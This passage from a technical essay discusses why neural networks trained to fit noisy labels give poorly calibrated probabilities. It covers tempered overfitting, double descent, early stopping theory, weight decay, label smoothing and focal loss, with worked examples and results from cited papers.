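The same architectures generalise well when the labels are real. Inception reached about 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or weight decay, and 89% with both. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes from these results that the learning algorithm generalises well even though its model class is not simple. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set by learning the remaining signal and memorising the exceptions. Test error rose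 steadily with the proportion of random labels.

Research from 2005 found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that newer image classifiers were more accurate but overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. Most of the models they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Deeper networks, wider networks and networks with less weight decay were worse calibrated, although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

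In one CIFAR-100 run, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues wrote that "overfitting manifests in probabilistic error rather than classification error".

### Which test examples raise the loss

Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, found that while the average test loss rose, the loss kept falling for most examples and rose steeply for a small minority. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, avoiding weight decay and other regularisation as far as possible. In one experiment they trained 95 networks, with between 7 and 2,000 hidden units, until each fitted all 5,000 training digits. As validation loss rose from its lowest point, accuracy tended to fall in the small networks and improve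 in the larger ones.

Venter and colleagues checked whether the same examples were always responsible by marking a validation example as an outlier whenever its loss was more than 1.5 times the interquartile range above the upper quartile. Examples with extreme losses at the end of training had usually been outliers for most of it, and a large majority of examples were never outliers. Some weights grew markedly over the same period, which suggests that they were growing to fit unusual training examples.

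This explains how a classifier can improve on most images while its average loss gets worse. However, images of digits and clothes have almost no label noise, so only a few test labels contradict the network's answer. If every patient instead has a survival probability of 0.8, any prediction made from the image will be wrong for at least 20% of new patients on average, however long the network trains.

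### Newer architectures

The trend towards overconfidence did not hold for all later image models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. The Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer families, which do not use convolutions, were accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet. Within most families, larger models had somewhat higher calibration error but made fewer mistakes.

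The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one convolutional model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After they rescaled the logits to remove average overconfidence or underconfidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.9%, 1.8% and 1.9% respectively. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is important, but their comparison does not show which part of it.

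*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the newer models ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8%. The newer models' calibration often improved on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, because corruption lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, which offset some of the underconfidence.

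We would not expect underconfidence from a network that has minimised cross-entropy on fixed labels, since each further reduction in that loss comes from higher confidence. The newer models use heavy pretraining and regularisation, which change both the objective and how closely training approaches its minimum. The pattern also varied with the data. On four medical imaging datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

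We can learn little about noisy labels from these results. A photograph in ImageNet usually determines its category, so the ECE mostly measures how well a model's confidence matches its error rate, not whether the model recovers a probability such as 0.8. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard recalibration methods assume a single correct label for each example. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred animal a cat and 40% call it a dog, and the dataset records the majority answer. A model that assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99 can be well calibrated against the recorded labels but wrong about how people would label the image.

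### Between the training points

Because the empirical loss leaves the predictions for new patients open, implicit bias determines how far each memorised label affects nearby inputs.

The simplest example is the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new patient the label of the most similar patient in the training data. Suppose the likelier of two outcomes has a probability of 0.8 for every patient. With enough data, the nearest neighbour has almost the same true probability as the new patient, but its recorded outcome is a separate random draw. The rule is therefore wrong 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), as often as the memoriser is when it predicts a second outcome for the same patient. The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is 20%. More data can't close this gap, because a closer neighbour's outcome is just as random.

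A majority vote of the three nearest neighbours is wrong about 26% of the time. If the number of neighbours grows slowly with the dataset size n, for example as log n, the error tends to 20%. The proportion of neighbours with each label also tends to the true probability, but the rule no longer fits every training label.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by their test error as the number of examples goes to infinity:

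- **Benign:** the error tends to the Bayes error.
- **Tempered:** it tends to something worse than the Bayes error but better than guessing.
- **Catastrophic:** it is no better than guessing or, in regression, grows without limit.

The nearest-neighbour rule is an example of tempered overfitting. Fitting a polynomial of high enough degree to pass through every point is catastrophic, because the curve swings wildly between the points.

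Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the training labels and trained a convolutional network to tell animals from vehicles until it fitted every label, including the flipped ones. They then measured its error on correct test labels. The error rose with the proportion of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. In several such experiments the error was close to the proportion of flipped labels, as it would be with the nearest-neighbour rule. Even when every input had the same correct label, a three-layer network that fitted a few flipped labels did not learn to always predict the correct one.

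Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved a similar result for deep networks whose weights are 0 or 1. They chose a network that fits every training label either by taking the one with the fewest weights or by picking at random from all the weight settings of a larger network that fit the data. If each label is flipped independently with probability ε, both methods give an expected error close to 2ε(1 − ε), which is again 32% at ε = 0.2.

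The proof builds a network in which one part computes the true rule, another stores which training labels were flipped, and the final layers combine them. Storing the flips takes about 0.72 binary weights per example at ε = 0.2, which matches the 720 bits a memoriser needs for 1,000 patients. Harel and colleagues assume that the number of examples is large compared with the square of the input dimension, but not so large that inputs repeat. Neither way of choosing a network uses gradient descent, and the networks output labels instead of probabilities.

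### When interpolation gives good probabilities

A model that interpolates its training labels can still predict probabilities accurately. If we train on labels of 0 and 1 with squared error, the best prediction is p(y=1|x), and the excess test error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. A method that is benign for squared error therefore recovers the true probabilities at new inputs, even though its curve passes through 0 or 1 at every training input. The curve can do this with a very narrow spike at each training point.

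Mallinar and colleagues worked out when this happens for kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input. A kernel has a list of eigenvalues, which measure how readily it fits increasingly irregular functions. If the i-th eigenvalue falls like i^(−α) with α > 1, and the curve fits every label exactly, the test error tends to ασ², where σ² is the noise variance. If the eigenvalues fall much faster, as with the smooth Gaussian kernel, the error grows without limit. If they fall more slowly than any such power, or if a penalty stops the curve from fitting the labels exactly, the error tends to σ². The derivation uses an approximation from statistical physics, which their simulations support.

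For the Laplace kernel, whose bumps have sharp peaks, α is 1 + 1/d in d dimensions, so the excess error is σ²/d. When the true probability is 0.8, σ² is 0.16. If the formula also holds for labels of 0 and 1, the RMS error of the predicted probabilities is 0.4 with one input dimension, about 0.13 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred. The error shrinks in higher dimensions because the spikes occupy less of the space in which new inputs fall. Very wide ReLU networks trained with squared error behave similarly.

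Under squared error, a model fits a label exactly when its output reaches 0 or 1, and going further would not reduce the loss. Under cross-entropy, an exact fit would require an infinite logit, so training keeps scaling up the whole function, including its values between the training points.

### Double descent

Statisticians long expected test error to fall and then rise as a model gained parameters. In double descent, the error falls again once the model is more than large enough to fit every training label. Venter and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that models generalise poorly near the smallest size that can fit the whole training set, and better when they are slightly smaller or larger. Early stopping almost removes this peak in test error.

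Linear regression shows why the peak occurs. When the number of features p equals the number of examples n, only one weight vector fits every label, and noise can make it very large. With more features, many weight vectors fit, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the shortest. For Gaussian features, label noise with variance σ² adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error when p is below n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. With 1,000 examples, the added error is about σ² at 500 features, 110σ² at 990, 10σ² at 1,100 and 0.1σ² at 10,000. These figures cover only the noise, and the shortest weight vector can also miss part of the signal when p is much larger than n.

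With squared error, the second descent can improve the predicted probabilities as well as the classifications. With cross-entropy, a larger model beyond the separability threshold may rank the labels better, but if the labels are noisy, its population loss still goes to infinity as training continues. As model size grows, the final test error can therefore descend twice, while the final cross-entropy does not come back down. In practice, the loss measured for a large model depends on when training stopped, not just on its number of parameters.

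### Correct rankings and wrong probabilities

Most proofs of benign overfitting assume that the inputs have many dimensions compared with the number of examples. For example, Mallinar and colleagues cite a result by Frei and co-authors for two-layer networks, in which the number of examples can grow at most in proportion to the dimension. In most real tasks the dimension is fixed while the dataset grows, which is one reason Mallinar and colleagues expect tempered overfitting.

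Overfitting can do little harm to a linear classifier's accuracy and still make its probabilities wrong. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one informative measurement, equal to +100 or −100, whose sign matches the outcome 80% of the time, and 100,000 irrelevant measurements, each an independent Gaussian with variance 1. Each patient's irrelevant measurements form a vector almost perpendicular to every other patient's, so logistic regression can use them to change one training patient's score with little effect on anyone else's.

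We scale the approximate maximum-margin direction so that every training patient has a margin of at least 1. The informative measurement then contributes 0.59 to each score, with the same sign as the measurement. The irrelevant measurements supply the missing 0.41 for the 800 or so patients who follow the rule. For the 200 exceptions, they contribute 1.59 in the direction opposite to the informative measurement, so the model fits every label.

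For a new patient, the irrelevant measurements contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of only about 0.08. This is almost never enough to outweigh the 0.59, so the model predicts the more likely outcome and its error is 20%, equal to the Bayes error.

As well as high dimension, this requires an informative measurement large enough for the model to use it instead of memorising every patient through the irrelevant ones. If the informative measurement were +1 or −1, it would contribute only about 0.006 to the score, and the model would choose the likelier outcome for just 52% of new patients.

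Even in the favourable case, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector. When the model gives the training outcomes a probability of 0.999, it gives a typical new patient's likelier outcome a probability of about 0.98, although the true probability is 0.8. Its expected loss is then 0.84, compared with 0.500 for the true probabilities. With further training, the predictions approach certainty and the expected loss grows without limit, while the error rate stays at 20%. A shorter weight vector in the same direction would give new patients' likelier outcomes probabilities centred on 0.8, but it would give the training outcomes a probability of only about 0.91.

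## What does stopping early change?

Stopping gradient descent early is one way to keep the weight vector short. In the example with one weight and a true probability of 0.8, the weight passes the correct value, ln 4, at about t = 4.4, so stopping there gives exactly the right prediction. With thousands of weights, the benefit is less obvious because the path may never come near the true weights. Wu and colleagues proved that the population loss goes to infinity if training never stops, but that with enough data the path first passes through models whose probabilities are nearly correct.

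### More dimensions than examples

The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, and the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w\*·x)) for some true weight vector w\*, so a logistic model can represent the true probabilities exactly. The standard deviation of the true logit stays bounded, so a constant share of the labels is unpredictable however large the training set is. The inputs vary in at least n dimensions, which makes n training examples separable. Gradient descent starts from w = 0, where the model predicts 0.5 for every input.

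Wu and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions. The variance of the i-th coordinate was 1/i², the first 100 true weights were 1, and the rest were 0. With a suitable stopping time, the population loss and classification error were both close to their lowest possible values, but both rose again as gradient descent began to fit every label.

### Why the stopped weights stay short

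The proof rests on a lemma that compares gradient descent with any fixed weight vector u, called the comparator. If the loss is convex and the step size η is at most one over its maximum curvature, then after t steps

L_n(w_t) + ‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) ≤ L_n(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt)

So gradient descent reaches a training loss at most ‖u‖²/(2ηt) above that of u, and this bound shrinks as training continues. The further w_t is from u, the less its loss can exceed that of u.

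Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, give a short proof of a more general version. Convexity and the small step size imply that each step satisfies

2η(L_n(w_{s+1}) − L_n(u)) ≤ ‖w_s − u‖² − ‖w_{s+1} − u‖²

Summing this over t steps cancels the intermediate distances on the right, leaving ‖u‖² − ‖w_t − u‖². The training loss never rises, so each term on the left is at least 2η(L_n(w_t) − L_n(u)). Dividing by 2ηt gives the lemma.

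Now let the comparator be w\*, and suppose training stops at the first step t where the training loss is no higher than that of w\*. The loss at w_{t−1} was still higher, so by the lemma w_{t−1} was within ‖w\*‖ of w\*. The length of w_{t−1} was therefore at most 2‖w\*‖, and the small final step adds little to that.

The memoriser had no such limit on the length of its weights. For linear models with a weight vector of length at most B, the gap between training and population loss is at most of order B√(tr(Σ)/n), where tr(Σ) is the average squared length of an input. This bound depends on the number of dimensions only through tr(Σ). The stopped model's population loss is therefore close to its training loss. That training loss is no higher than the training loss of w\*, which is close to the population loss of w\*.

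### Recovering the probabilities

When tr(Σ)‖w\*‖² is at least 1, the resulting bound on the excess population loss, with probability 1 − δ, is a constant times

ln(n/δ) · √(tr(Σ)‖w\*‖²/n)

This bound goes to zero as n grows. With infinitely many dimensions, w\* can have infinite length. If it does, we keep only the comparator's k most important components, and the bound gains a term for the components we drop. Both terms go to zero if k grows slowly with n, much as in the method of sieves.

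The mean squared error of the probabilities is at most half the excess loss, so gradient descent stopped early recovers p(y|x) in the limit for every problem of this kind. Wu and colleagues call this squared error "calibration error", although it is stricter than calibration.

The bound is loose for realistic sample sizes. With the values from the simulation, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, it allows an excess loss of about 4 nats, whereas predicting 0.5 for everyone has a total loss of 0.693. When w\* has finite length, a second theorem gives a faster rate, which is about n^(−2/3) for a covariance like the one in the simulation. Neither theorem identifies the best stopping time, and the evidence that stopping helps with 1,000 examples comes from the simulation.

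### Training to the end

Without early stopping, predictions tend to 0 or 1, so the squared error at an input with true probability p tends to at least the smaller of p² and (1 − p)², even if the model picks the likelier label. In the simulated problem, the true logit has a standard deviation of about 1.28, which implies an RMS error of at least 0.32. Before training, the model predicts 0.5 for every input, with an RMS error of 0.25, so training to the end makes its probabilities less accurate.

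Shortening the final weight vector would reduce this error, but its direction can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues show this by comparing classification errors, which do not depend on the length of the weights. They consider problems in which only a few directions of the input affect the label and the number of dimensions is roughly n ln n. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an error rate that exceeds the Bayes error by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. When w\* has finite length, the first theorem implies that stopped gradient descent has an excess error of at most order n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithms, so halving that bound takes about 16 times as many examples.

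*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) removes the assumption that only a few directions matter. Each class is a Gaussian cluster, and some labels are flipped at random. Gradient descent stops when the weight vector reaches four times the length of the ideal one. If the variances of the inputs fall fast enough from one direction to the next, no method has a better worst-case rate. For variances that fall like 1/i², the excess error of the stopped classifier shrinks like n^(−2/3). When the dimension is also about n log n, the excess error of any linear classifier that fits all the labels shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

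This result covers only classification accuracy. With 10% of the labels flipped, the true probability always lies between 0.1 and 0.9, but a linear logistic model with nonzero weights gives probabilities near 0 or 1 to inputs far from the boundary. Stopping early can therefore find nearly the best classifier in this problem, but no linear logistic model can match p(y|x) everywhere.

### Stopping as a penalty on the weights

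An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which gives even separable data a finite minimiser, u_λ. To compare it with t steps of gradient descent, we set λ = 1/(ηt) and use u_λ as the comparator in the lemma. The right-hand side is then the penalised loss at its minimum. The penalised loss of w_t exceeds that minimum by at least (λ/2)‖w_t − u_λ‖², so rearranging gives

‖w_t − u_λ‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2

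The angle between w_t and u_λ is therefore at most 45 degrees, and w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as u_λ. These bounds hold at every stopping time for every convex loss with bounded curvature, provided the step size is small enough. In the example with one weight and one label, gradient flow reaches a weight of 4.57 at t = 100, which gives a probability of 0.990. The matching penalty of 0.01 gives a weight of 3.36 and a probability of 0.966.

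The guarantee allows a wide range of probabilities. If the penalised model predicts 0.8 for some patient, a weight vector in the same direction could predict anything from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on where its length falls in the allowed range. The link between stopping and penalising is tighter in special cases. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes earlier theory for least squares, which treats stopping as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and weakens as training continues. In experiments on linear, logistic and Poisson regression, Paik and colleagues found that stopped and penalised models behaved very similarly.

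On separable data, both paths go to infinity in the maximum-margin direction. Wu and colleagues prove that, with suitably matched penalties, the distance between the paths goes to zero if the support vectors span the same space as the whole training set. They also give a counterexample with two training examples, both labelled +1, at (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1. Both examples have the same margin in the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0), but the first alone determines that direction.

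The second example still affects training, because increasing the second weight lowers that example's loss. Under gradient descent, the second weight grows like (1/γ₂) ln w₁, where w₁ is the first weight. On the penalised path it is smaller by about (1/γ₂) ln ln w₁, because the penalty acts on it throughout. The distance between the paths therefore grows without bound, whichever penalty we match to each stopping time. It grows very slowly, since ln ln w₁ is only 1.9 when w₁ is 1,000. The angle between the paths still goes to zero.

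### Shallow networks

Logistic regression recovers p(y|x) only if the true logit is linear in the inputs. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (Ji, Li and Telgarsky, 2021) removes this restriction by using a ReLU network with one hidden layer, in which gradient descent trains only the hidden units' input weights. The inputs must be bounded, but p(y|x) can be any function of them. As the number of examples, the width and the training time grow together, the population loss tends to its minimum and the predicted probabilities converge to the true ones in mean square.

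The proof uses a lemma similar to the one for logistic regression. It also relies on the weights staying close to their random starting values, where the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed random features.

Unlike the theorems for logistic regression, this one includes a schedule that requires no knowledge of the true probabilities, but the schedule is impractical. With 1,000 examples and a typical setting of its one free parameter, it calls for four steps of gradient descent on a network with 10^20 hidden units. The network could be much narrower if we knew how far the weights should move. The theorem is evidence that networks stopped early can recover arbitrary probabilities in principle, but it doesn't describe how people train them.

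Ji and colleagues showed that, with a single input variable and noisy labels, a classifier has an error rate above the Bayes error if it fits every label and predicts the shared label between neighbouring examples that agree. Suppose the more likely label has a probability of 0.8 everywhere, so the Bayes error is 20%. Two neighbours both have the less likely label 4% of the time, and between them the classifier is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its overall error is therefore at least 22.4%, however many examples it has. The result does not prove that stopping early is necessary, and it does not cover higher dimensions, where fitting the noise can do less harm.

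### Why the shared pattern comes first

Stopping early can help only if gradient descent learns the signal faster than the noise. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network first learned to predict the correct class, even for many mislabelled images, and later memorised the wrong labels.

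A linear classifier provably goes through the same two phases when the inputs form two Gaussian clusters. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to q − y, the difference between its predicted probability and its label. At the start these differences are all about the same size, so the correctly labelled majority determines the gradient's direction. As the model learns the correct labels, the differences shrink for those examples and grow for the wrongly labelled ones, until the wrongly labelled examples dominate the gradient.

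In the hospital example, 800 patients survived and 200 died. When the model predicts a 0.5 chance of survival for everyone, the survivors push the shared prediction up with a total strength of 800 × 0.5 = 400, and the deaths push it down with 200 × 0.5 = 100. At a prediction of 0.8, the pushes balance because 800 × 0.2 and 200 × 0.8 are both 160. Training can still lower the loss through features that distinguish individual patients, and each death now contributes four times as much to the gradient as each survivor. The shared prediction moves first because all 1,000 patients contribute to it, while a feature unique to one patient gets a contribution from that patient alone.

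Liu, Razavian and colleagues had a different goal from recovering p(y|x). A flipped CIFAR-10 label is a mistake in the data, so the ideal network would predict the correct class with certainty. The 200 patient deaths are real outcomes, so a network that ignored them and predicted survival with certainty would also be wrong.

### Networks that keep improving

Stopping early does not always improve classification. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 2,800 pictures of cats, 2,800 of dogs, and 1,400 of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. In small or shallow networks, test error on cats and dogs rose as the network memorised the cars. Large, deep convolutional networks reached their lowest test error after they had learned to classify every car as labelled, and the error hardly rose afterwards. The main experiments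 used squared error, but the pattern was similar with cross-entropy and with random labels on some of the cats and dogs.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová explain how this can happen in kernel regression with high-dimensional inputs. One part of the kernel learns a linear rule, and another lets the model fit each training example's label individually. The second part has almost no effect on new inputs, so their formulas imply that the fully trained model predicts like linear regression with an L2 penalty. The size of the penalty is the ratio of the second part's strength to the first's. Stopping early helps if this ratio is too small. If it is too large, the error falls throughout training but ends higher than it would with a smaller ratio. At the ratio between these two cases, the fully trained model has a lower error than any stopped model in this family of kernels. They leave open how deep networks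 come to behave similarly.

These experiments measure classification error, so they do not contradict the results on probabilities. If a fifth of the cats and dogs had random labels, a picture of a cat would have the label "cat" 90% of the time, and the most accurate classifier on the path could still be far too confident.

### Choosing when to stop

The stopping rules for logistic regression use w\*, which is unknown in practice, so people usually use the loss on a validation set of examples held out of training instead. We save a copy of the model after each epoch and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. The copies do not depend on the validation labels, so the law of large numbers applies to each of them, and there are few enough that choosing the best one causes little overfitting. Many people also use a "patience" rule, which ends training when the validation loss has not improved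 for a fixed number of epochs. This can end training too soon because the test loss sometimes falls again after its first minimum, as *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm* (2026) notes.

Stopping on accuracy usually selects a later model than stopping on cross-entropy. In the CIFAR-10 run by Soudry and colleagues, stopping on accuracy would select epoch 4,000 over epoch 50, although validation loss more than doubled between them. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in neural networks and boosted decision trees on 65 tabular datasets. Of the measures compared, cross-entropy gave the earliest stopping point on average, and accuracy gave a late one.

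Berta and colleagues divide validation loss into calibration error, which the best possible remapping of the model's outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. The two usually reach their minima at different times, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise between them. In image classifiers, calibration error often starts to rise while refinement error is still falling, so training stops after calibration error has reached its minimum but before refinement error has.

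They therefore recommend fitting a single multiplier for all the logits at each epoch, then choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after this rescaling. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, this gave a test loss of 0.983, compared with 1.015 when they chose the epoch by validation loss before rescaling and 1.001 when they chose it by accuracy. All three test losses were measured after rescaling, and accuracy was about 73% each time. On the tabular data, models chosen by accuracy often had a high loss even after rescaling.

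The best criterion also depends on the purpose of the model. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, compared criteria on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, judging the selected models by accuracy and two related measures. No criterion was best in every case. When the model could be chosen from all epochs, choosing it by the target measure often worked as well as or better than choosing it by a loss, but using that measure to decide when to stop training could give worse results. They did not test the predicted probabilities, so their findings offer little guidance to someone who needs a survival probability.

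Early stopping can only choose among the models that training passes through, whatever criterion it uses. In the linear scenario of the face experiment by Liu, Kaku and colleagues, even the network with the lowest validation loss had about twice the RMS error of one trained with fresh labels at every epoch.

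## What do weight decay, label smoothing and recalibration change?

Unlike early stopping, weight decay and label smoothing change the training loss. Recalibration adjusts the model's outputs after training. For each method, we can work out the new minimiser and compare it with p(y|x).

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds the L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average training loss, which keeps the minimiser finite even on separable data. For the single example x = 1 with label y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1w²/2. Its derivative is zero when

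0.1w = 1/(1 + e^w)

The solution is w ≈ 1.63, which gives a predicted probability of 0.84. The true probability does not appear in this equation. Matching a true probability of 0.8 would require λ = 0.144, and matching 0.99 would require λ = 0.0022.

More data do not correct the answer if λ stays the same. With any number of copies of this input, 80% of them labelled 1, the condition becomes 0.1w = 0.8 − 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the prediction is 0.71. The minimiser therefore differs from p(y|x) even with unlimited data. A Gaussian prior of fixed variance s² avoids this because it counts only once, however many labels there are. Dividing the log posterior by n gives λ = 1/(ns²), so the penalty on the average loss shrinks as the data grow. With s² = 10, the prediction is 0.787 for ten copies and 0.7999 for a thousand. (This is still MAP estimation, not posterior averaging.)

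The main benefit of weight decay comes from models that can explain the labels in more than one way. Suppose that in the hospital example, where every patient has a true survival probability of 0.8, the logit for patient i is w_0 + v_i. The weight w_0 is shared by everyone, and v_i affects only patient i. Raising all 1,000 logits by 1 costs λ/2 if the model uses the shared weight and 1,000 times as much if it uses the individual ones. At the minimum,

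v_i = (y_i − q_i)/(nλ) and w_0 = Σ_i v_i

where q_i is the predicted survival probability. Solving these equations for 800 survivors and 200 deaths gives the following predictions.

| λ | Recorded survivors | Recorded deaths | New patients | Expected loss on second outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.521 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.501 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.510 |
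| 0.0001 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.687 |

With λ = 0.01, the model almost recovers the true probabilities, although it has enough parameters to memorise every outcome. A stronger penalty pulls the shared weight too far towards zero, and a weaker one lets the individual weights fit the noise. The training loss is always lowest with no penalty, so we have to choose λ by comparing the fitted models on held-out data.

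The best λ should shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/n in this model. If λ = 1/n, each individual weight is y_i − q_i however large n is, and the model keeps predicting about 0.83 for recorded survivors and 0.68 for recorded deaths. If λ = 1/√n, the individual weights and weight decay's pull on the shared weight both go to zero as n grows.

Tuning weight decay can greatly improve a real network's probabilities. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, chose its strength by validation loss on four datasets. For single networks on CIFAR-10, tuning lowered the test loss from 0.447 without weight decay to 0.160, the expected calibration error (ECE) from 5.8% to 1.2%, and the classification error from 8.1% to 4.9%. On a dataset of 4,110 graphs with two classes, the loss fell from 1.072 to 0.480 even though the classification error rose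 from 19.0% to 20.1%. On Covertype, a table of about 581,000 records of forest land, the loss fell only from 0.092 to 0.088.

The best strength λ was about 0.003 for the graphs, 0.0008 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 0.00006 for both Covertype and 120,000 news articles. This is consistent with λ shrinking as n grows, but the four networks also had different architectures. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay also narrows the gap between training and validation loss in language-model pretraining.

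A single weight decay penalty affects both a network's confidence and the features it learns, so the best value for one may harm the other. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) finds that tuning weight decay across all layers of a graph neural network to correct its confidence often lowers accuracy. It recommends reducing the penalty only in the last layer, which raises confidence.

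### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training labels instead of penalising the weights. With K classes, it moves a fraction ε of the probability from the recorded label and spreads it evenly over all the classes. The target for class k is

(1 − ε)·1[k = y] + ε/K

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) sets ε = 0.1. With ten classes, the target is then 0.91 for the recorded label and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the minimiser gives the recorded label a probability of 0.91 on every example that occurs once. It does this for a clear photograph of a cat and for a blurred animal that could be a dog.

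With unlimited data, averaging the targets over the true labels gives the population minimiser:

q(k|x) = (1 − ε)p(k|x) + ε/K

With unlimited data, label smoothing with weight ε over K classes moves the minimiser of cross-entropy from p(y|x) to a blend of p(y|x) and the uniform distribution. The two are equal only where p(y|x) is uniform. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a true probability of 0.8 becomes 0.77. Subtracting ε/K and dividing by 1 − ε would undo this bias. On a finite dataset, however, the same correction turns the minimiser's predictions back into the observed label frequencies, which are 0 or 1 for inputs that occur once.

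*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the smoothed loss, up to constants, as ordinary cross-entropy plus ε/(1 − ε) times the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. This divergence is infinite if any class has zero predicted probability, so the minimiser is never certain. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) interprets the loss as MAP estimation of the predicted probabilities. But label smoothing adds the same pull towards uniformity with every example, so its effect doesn't weaken as an input recurs, unlike that of a fixed prior on the input's probabilities.

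For the hospital's memoriser, smoothing with ε = 0.1 limits the confidence to 0.95, and the expected loss on second outcomes is 0.99. The best value for this model is ε = 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.68 and the loss to 0.627. The memoriser has the same loss at its best fixed confidence, because smoothing does not change which patients get high or low predictions. With unlimited data, smoothing with ε = 0.64 would make the model predict 0.61 where the true probability is 0.8.

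### Focal loss, mixup and flooding

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

−(1 − q)^γ log q

Here q is the probability of the recorded label, and γ = 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that for γ > 0 the population minimiser ranks the classes correctly but does not generally equal p(y|x). With two classes, it gives the more likely class too low a probability unless that class's true probability is 0.5 or 1. At γ = 2, a true probability of 0.91 becomes 0.70, and 0.8 becomes 0.63. The paper also derives a formula that maps these outputs back to the true probabilities without further training.

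On an example that occurs once, focal loss is still lowest at q = 1, so its empirical minimiser is still the memoriser, but training approaches it more slowly. If each example has its own logit and γ = 2, each extra nine in the probability (from 0.99 to 0.999, for example) takes gradient flow about 1,000 times as long as the one before, compared with ten times under cross-entropy.

Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain why focal loss can improve calibration on test data. They decompose focal loss into a map that raises confidence, followed by a proper loss. Training fits the raised probabilities to the labels, so the network's own outputs are underconfident on the training set. On new data, this underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

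Experiments by Charoenphakdee and colleagues support this explanation. The γ with the lowest ECE was 2 for a 110-layer network trained on all of CIFAR-10, 3 for the same network trained on a tenth of it, and 0 for an eight-layer network trained on the whole dataset. More overfitting therefore required a larger correction in the opposite direction. Their formula for recovering the true probabilities made calibration worse on CIFAR-10 with standard training, because the network was not near the population minimiser that the formula assumes.

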